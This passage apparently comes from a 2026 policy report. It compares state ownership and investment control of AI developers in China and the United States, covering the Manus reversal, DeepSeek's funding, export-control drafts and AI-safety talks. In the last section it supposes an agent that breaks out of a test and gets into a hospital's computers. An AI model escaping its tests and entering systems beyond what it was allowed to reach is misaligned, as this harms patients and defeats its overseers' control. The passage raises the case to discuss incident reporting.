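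Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China was 12 to 18 months behind and had a twentieth of the computing power, according to Phoenix Tech's *Record of Liang Wenfeng's Financing Meeting* (2026), a summary of a leaked transcript. Liang may have been counting models that American companies had not released, which Raschka's method leaves out.

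Liang thinks money matters, despite a lag of a few months on a sixth of the spending. Stan quotes him as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Money also buys less in China, because export controls make the best Nvidia chips scarce and far more expensive there. If DeepSeek had spent its whole October round on B300 servers, it would have got about 44,000 chips at Chinese prices and more than 220,000 elsewhere. While the supply of chips is fixed, extra state money for model developers mostly raises the price they all pay.

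State money can increase chip supply if it goes into factories. Liang told investors that the software around Chinese chips was good enough and that the bottleneck was production capacity, which the state's chip funds are meant to expand. But factories take years to build, and Washington can change its rules faster than that. In November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese firms from renting overseas data centres equipped with Nvidia hardware, Stan reports.

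Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, thinks that finance will probably limit China more than chips will in the long run. Chips may still hold Chinese developers back until domestic factories catch up, and after that the state's money would matter more than it does now.

China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes a Chinese commentator who argues that state funds and banks supply the "patient capital" that an expensive industry with slow returns needs. However, AI firms backed by guidance funds still produced less software than privately backed ones. Moonshot supports the argument better, because it is partly state-owned and makes the best open-weight model. But nobody knows how far private money could have replaced the state's, partly because Beijing now restricts which foreign investors Moonshot may accept.

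### Manus and the closing of both capital markets

Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations. For models between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, investors only have to notify the Treasury. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so an American could probably have invested in the company by notifying the Treasury, if Liang had been selling shares.

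The rule also exempts listed shares that carry no special rights. Americans could therefore buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax once the companies listed in Hong Kong. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations, so the terms may change by spring 2027.

In late April 2026 the NDRC, China's planning agency, privately told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital in funding rounds without its approval, according to *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Because the order was private, it is unclear whether other developers received it or whether it still stands in the same form.

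The trigger was Meta's purchase of Manus, whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports. Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022. In 2025 the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which took it outside the American limits on investing in Chinese AI (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). Meta bought it on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion.

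In April the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus on national security grounds. By August Manus was telling some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that by September the founders were running Manus independently again and there was talk of Tencent becoming its largest shareholder.

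No report mentions a Chinese state shareholder in Manus, and the NDRC did not need one to undo the sale of the Singapore-based company. Other founders would now find the same move harder. Since 1 June 2026, new rules have let officials review transfers of money, technology and staff abroad, including technical experts, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

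State ownership may be as much a result of the split in capital markets as a cause of it. Lazarus cites data from the research firm PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The market shrank from $23.3 billion of deals in 2021 to between $10 billion and $11 billion a year since 2024.

Most of that fall came before either government's restrictions took effect. Investors may have left because they anticipated the American rule, which the White House announced in August 2023, or because of Beijing's crackdown on internet companies. Either way, a state fund that keeps investing while others leave gains market share without driving them out.

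The restrictions make state money harder to refuse. Moonshot was raising $1 billion when the April order arrived. If a founder can no longer use an American fund's offer to bargain with a state fund, the state fund can ask for better terms. DeepSeek avoided this problem because Chinese investors wanted more of its shares than it would sell, but few developers attract that much demand.

### What made foreign governments suspicious

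American politicians have used ByteDance's golden share as evidence against TikTok. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, about the Chinese state's 1% stake and board seat in ByteDance's Chinese unit, and noted that Chew had been appointed the day after the deal closed. Chew replied that the stake concerned the Chinese business and that the timing was a coincidence.

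The law that Congress passed three months later would have applied to TikTok even without the golden share. It covers apps that are at least 20% owned by people or entities from a country that Washington classes as an adversary, and it treats a private founder's shares the same as a government's. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, the justices relied on the data TikTok collects and on Chinese laws that require companies to help the state. Washington also accepted a state shareholder in the deal that kept TikTok running in America, which gave Abu Dhabi's state investor MGX 15% of the new American company.

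American blacklists also include companies with few or no state shareholders. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, which had state shareholders, on its export blacklist, saying the company's research helped modernise China's military. The same month the Pentagon named Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which are mainly private, as Chinese military companies. Both companies called this a mistake.

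Texas, New York, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, more than a year before the national AI fund bought any shares in the company. Officials cited the risk that user data would reach Beijing. State ownership cannot explain these bans, because DeepSeek had no known state owner at the time.

State stakes could still make suspicion of Chinese AI firms harder to dispel. In April 2025 a House committee accused DeepSeek of copying American models, training on restricted Nvidia chips and sending users' data through systems linked to China Mobile. China Mobile has since bought a small indirect stake in DeepSeek. Critics could now call it an owner, although the stake gives it no obvious access to users' data.

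Open weights limit the damage to trust. A bank in Brazil can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own computers, so the developer's shareholders don't see its data. But a downloaded model may still repeat official rhetoric, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Even so, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

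US allies show little sign of distrusting companies because Washington owns part of them. Intel warned investors that the government's stake might hurt its foreign sales, but no ally appears to have restricted its products because of the stake. In China, an industry body called for a security review of Intel's chips in October 2024, ten months before the American government agreed to take a stake.

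Washington's power to give orders to AI firms has alarmed allies more than state ownership has. In June 2026 it briefly barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). A German ministry that depends on an American model would have the same reason to worry whether or not Washington held 5% of the model's developer.

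### How alike the two systems have become

Both governments now hold golden shares, take stakes in chipmakers and decide which foreigners may invest in AI companies. They may also come to control exports of models in similar ways. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, 2026), China would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that threshold.

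The commerce ministry exempts technology already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reports, so the draft would not stop people from downloading the weights Moonshot has published. China has not adopted the list, but companies must already declare exports of the technologies on it, according to The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country.

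The US government's veto over US Steel's plants works much like the Chinese government's veto over ByteDance's choice of editor-in-chief, but the US veto protects factory jobs in Illinois, while the Chinese one protects political control of what people read. The US government has no comparable right over any company's content or at any frontier AI developer.

The clearest difference between the two systems is that American companies and their shareholders can fight the government in court and sometimes win, as Anthropic did in California. When China's NDRC ordered Meta to give up Manus, Meta complied, and there is no public record of a Chinese AI company suing over a golden share.

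How much a company discloses about a state's stake depends more on whether the company is listed than on which government owns the shares. American securities law required Intel to publish its contract, and it required Weibo, whose shares trade in New York, to describe the state's veto in an annual report. ByteDance and the American laser start-up xLight are private, so neither has had to publish such terms. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, its prospectus may reveal more about the national fund's rights than two funding rounds have.

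Companies' *freedom to refuse* is harder to compare because it depends on what they are refusing. DeepSeek had plenty of offers and could take state money on its own terms. A Chinese chatbot developer cannot refuse the internet regulator, because it must register before launch. In the United States, Intel's board gave in to the Commerce Department, while Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its military work and still listed on Nasdaq nine months later. It seems very unlikely that a Chinese developer could publicly defy the army and then list in Shanghai the same year.

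The two systems may also be becoming more alike because they face the same kind of industry. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with American policy, cites research on green industry in China, the EU, Britain and the United States, which found that governments tended to let industry lead and gave it open-ended support where the technology was uncertain and a few global companies dominated. Frontier AI fits that description, which might explain why both governments have mostly left founders in control of the leading developers.

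### State owners and agreements on AI risk

PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States made progress in the autumn of 2026 in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Neither government is known to have used its shares to support such an agreement, so how state ownership would affect one is conjecture.

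A state shareholder could help the government learn about problems early. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese developer broke out of a test and got into an American hospital's computers. Beijing could warn Washington only if the developer told someone in government, and a state-appointed director might hear about it at the next board meeting. A law requiring companies to report such incidents within a day could inform Beijing sooner, and it would also cover developers with no state shareholder.

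State ownership might also make a government's promises easier to believe, as G42's ties to the Emirati state probably did. With 0.39% of the votes in DeepSeek, Beijing could still claim that a private company had ignored its instructions, a claim that would be hard to make if it owned a controlling stake.

On the other hand, a government that owned shares in developers or chipmakers would lose money by agreeing to a joint pause in training, just as it would by passing a strict safety law at home. Each side might also suspect the other of breaking the deal to protect its investment, and inspectors might have more trouble getting into a laboratory that its government treated as a state asset.

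A state that owned shares in both American and Chinese AI developers would have more reason than other shareholders to want a slower race because, like a fund with votes in every American developer, it would gain little when one company took another's customers by skipping safety tests. Abu Dhabi might have become such an owner if G42 had not sold its ByteDance shares before MGX bought into OpenAI and Anthropic.
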